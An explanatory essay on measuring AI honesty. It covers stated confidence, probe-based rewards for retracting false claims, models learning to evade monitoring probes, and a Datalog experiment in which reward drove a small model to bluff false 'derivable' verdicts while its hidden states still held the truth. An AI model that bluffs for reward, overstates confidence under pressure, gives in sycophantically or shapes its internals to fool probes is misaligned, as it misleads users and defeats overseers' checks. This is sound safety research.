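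Good calibration on neutral questions tells us little about whether a model is honest. It shows that the model can state its confidence accurately, but the model might still overstate it when doing so is rewarded.

MASK can't settle whether stated confidence is honest, because it tests claims rather than probabilities. Its definition of belief also excludes many of the cases where confidence matters most. A model that answers York 80% of the time would give that answer in all of three independent samples only about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). When the answers are inconsistent, the benchmark records no belief, so none of the model's statements can count as a lie.

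One could adapt the design by asking for a confidence level both times. A model might give York 66% when asked neutrally. The second prompt could say that a client will cancel a contract unless the model is at least 90% sure. An honest model would still say 66%. The second prompt mustn't offer new evidence for York, because the model could then sincerely revise its estimate. Ren and colleagues exclude such prompts from MASK for this reason. Running the test before and after calibration training would show whether the training makes reports more resistant to pressure. Using the same answers in both runs would help, since a change of answer can justify a change of confidence.

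### When a probe becomes the teacher

Most evidence that trained reports match an internal state comes from probes, and some of those probes were also used in the training. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) uses probes to supply the reward in reinforcement learning, which goes further than using their scores as labels, though it trains a model to fix its own false claims, not to state its confidence.

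Gemma-3-12B-IT wrote long answers to factual questions. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, picked out the claims and checked them with web searches. Prasad and colleagues used these grades to fit probes on the original Gemma's hidden states. One probe located claims in the text, and another estimated whether each claim was false. When the second probe flagged a claim, Gemma had to decide in a separate context whether to maintain, retract or correct it, and write a response. Two further probes scored the retractions and corrections. The reward was the corresponding probe's score multiplied by ratings of how readable and relevant the response was.

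After 360 training steps, the complete system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model, but only part of this reduction came from the training. Ten points came from the trained model making fewer false claims initially, and 13 came from its retractions and corrections. The other 35 came from inserting those retractions and corrections while Gemma was still writing, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. The original Gemma, with the same monitoring and inserted corrections, had a reduction comparable to the trained model's 31% without insertion.

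The experiment is another case of the gap between what a model represents and what it states. For each false claim, Prasad and colleagues sampled 256 responses from the untrained Gemma and chose among them using either the probes or Gemma's own ratings from 1 to 10. Responses chosen with the probes resolved the claim nearly 15 percentage points more often than those chosen with Gemma's ratings.

Optimizing a model against a probe could make the probe unreliable, because the model might learn to produce hidden states that score well without improving its responses. Prasad and colleagues reduced this risk by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma, which processed the trained model's text. They then used the probes to select the best of 32 responses, first with the frozen model's hidden states and then with the trained model's. Success rates, as graded by Gemini, were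 about the same either way. This check used a single training run, and it shows that the probes still ranked responses well but doesn't establish that their scores kept the same meaning. The researchers say that further optimization might still teach the model to evade the probes.

According to *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a model is most likely to learn to evade a probe when gradients pass through the probe's score. A reward or penalty based on a probe can change what the model writes, which is usually the aim, but with these gradients, training can also change the hidden states so that the same text gets a better score. In the paper's experiments, the original probe stayed largely reliable when no gradient passed through its score, and newly fitted linear probes recovered the concept in most settings.

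One of their tests reduced sycophancy, the tendency to give in when a user objects, by penalizing the model for relying on a direction in its hidden states. That direction's AUROC for detecting sycophancy fell from 0.981 to 0.931, but a new linear probe still separated the cases perfectly. In a more extreme example, Fel and colleagues removed linear information about the background from one layer of an image model that classified birds. The original linear probe's AUROC for the background fell to 0.44 and a new linear probe reached only 0.59, but a nonlinear probe stayed above 0.98. A probe can therefore fail after training even though the information is still there.

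Confidence training with fixed labels carries little of this risk, because no gradient passes through the probe. But a model that has inherited the probe's errors will still agree with it. Suppose a probe gives a score of 66% to a group of answers of which only 40% are right, and the model learns to say 66%. The model and the probe then agree perfectly. Grading new answers would expose the 26-point calibration error, but there is no answer key for the model's internal state. If the probe misread that state, its agreement with the model can't reveal the mistake, because the model was trained to agree with it.

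A better test of faithfulness needs a measure that was not used in training, such as a separate probe. An intervention would still be needed to show that the stated confidence depends on the information the probe detects.

### False verdicts and a probe from before training

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, examined models whose reward had led them to give false verdicts, using a probe that was not involved in training. Their main task used Datalog, a simple logic language. Given some facts and rules, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model had to call a statement derivable and give a proof, or call it underivable and list everything that did follow. A program checked the proof or the list.

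The reward deliberately paid a fixed amount b for answering "derivable" without a valid proof. On an underivable problem, this answer is a bluff that always pays. The honest answer pays r only if the list passes the check, which happens with probability p. The honest answer therefore earns more on average when

p · r / b > 1

Before reinforcement learning, the model's lists passed 77% of the time on problems with proofs two levels deep. If both rewards were set to 1, the average reward would be 0.77 for honesty and 1 for bluffing. In the experiments, models stayed honest when the ratio of the average reward for honesty to that for bluffing was above 1, and ended up bluffing when it was well below 1. When it was just below 1, some models recovered because practice made their lists more accurate before the honest answers had disappeared.

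Before this training, Bottman and Oblomkov had fitted a linear probe on the model's hidden states to separate derivable from underivable problems. They then applied it unchanged to ten models that had collapsed on the two-level problems. The probe still ranked derivable problems above underivable ones, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99, so the hidden states still contained a distinction that the models' reports no longer showed.

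However, the probe's original cutoff no longer worked. With it, the probe classed 55% to 98% of the underivable problems as derivable, in agreement with the models' false answers. The probe could still discriminate between the two kinds of problem, but its calibration was off. Someone using it as a lie detector would have missed most of the bluffs without fresh graded examples to reset the cutoff.

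The shift also makes it less certain what the probe measured. Before reinforcement learning, the model had answered almost every underivable problem honestly, so the probe's training data couldn't separate the truth from the answer the model was about to give. The probe's direction may reflect both, which would explain why the scores moved towards "derivable" along with the answers. The remaining separation shows that information about the truth was still present. Bottman and Oblomkov call the behaviour bluffing, which fits the mismatch between verdict and internal information, but it is less clear that the models' internal estimate was unaffected.

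These were yes-or-no verdicts from a small model on an artificial task, but a similar reward could affect stated confidence. If a developer trains a model to report calibrated numbers and then trains it further on ratings that favour confident answers, its stated confidence may rise again while its hidden states still separate right answers from wrong ones. The developer could use a probe saved from before the further training to check that it still ranks right answers above wrong ones, but would need new graded answers to find out which probe score now corresponds to 66%.
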